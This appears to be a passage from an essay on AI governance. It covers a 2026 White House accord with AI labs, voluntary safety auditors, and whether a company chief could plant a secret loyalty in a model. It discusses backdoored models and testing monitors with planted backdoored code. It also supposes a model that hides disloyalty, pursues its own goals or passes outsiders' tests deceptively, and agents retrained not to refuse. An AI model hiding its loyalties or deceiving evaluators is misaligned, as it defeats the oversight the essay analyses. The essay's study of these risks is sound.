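On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The accord contained four commitments and no dates. The companies agreed on dates in December, with xAI's owner SpaceX taking its place, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

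- By 31 December, each company will set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

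An auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own standards is unlikely to find a secret loyalty in its model. Forethought thinks a proper search needs access to the model's internal workings, its training data, and ideally the code that produced it, along with a history of every change. The companies haven't publicly promised their auditors that access.

METR's work at Anthropic shows how far a cooperative company will currently go in allowing outside evaluation. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators explain that they could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company wanted to keep information from other AI developers, which is a reasonable motive, but a company leader with something to hide could give the same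 explanation. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through.

Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. These evaluators would be much harder to mislead than an auditor who visits once a year. They might still miss anything the chief was also hiding from the risk teams.

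Auditors could estimate how many flaws a lab misses by planting harmless ones. US airport security officials do something similar when they project images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens and count how many the staff spot. An auditor could add backdoored code to a lab's work and see whether the AI monitors or the human reviewers caught it. Researchers have run tests like this on the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published one on the human reviewers.

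A company that hires its auditor voluntarily can choose a lenient one, restrict the work, or decline to renew the contract. Legally required audits, which Illinois will soon impose on large developers, are harder for a chief executive to avoid.

### Would the chief dare?

Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, because many people who would take power given an easy opportunity wouldn't spend years dismantling protections to create one. Such leaders might never seriously consider a secret loyalty if they knew it would mean getting past reviewers, logs and an outside auditor.

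The risk that the model is disloyal might also deter the chief. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, pointed out that a model able to hide its loyalty to the chief could also be hiding a lack of loyalty. The chief might help it gain power and then discover that it had been pursuing its own goals. Filan doubted that the head of a successful company, who has a very comfortable life, would accept even a one in 20 chance of that.

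Davidson was less reassured, because the chief could train a model to pass outsiders' tests and still trust the lab's own tests, which the model had never seen. A chief who was already willing to release the model might not think a secret loyalty added much risk. But Davidson agreed that a plotter would want to spread the model through the armed forces faster than competitors could spread theirs, and that a chief who worried about losing control of it would hesitate.

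Removing safeguards is risky for the chief as well. The chief would have to give several strange orders to replace the auditor, switch off the logs and retrain the agents not to refuse. As long as people carry out those orders, some may ask why.
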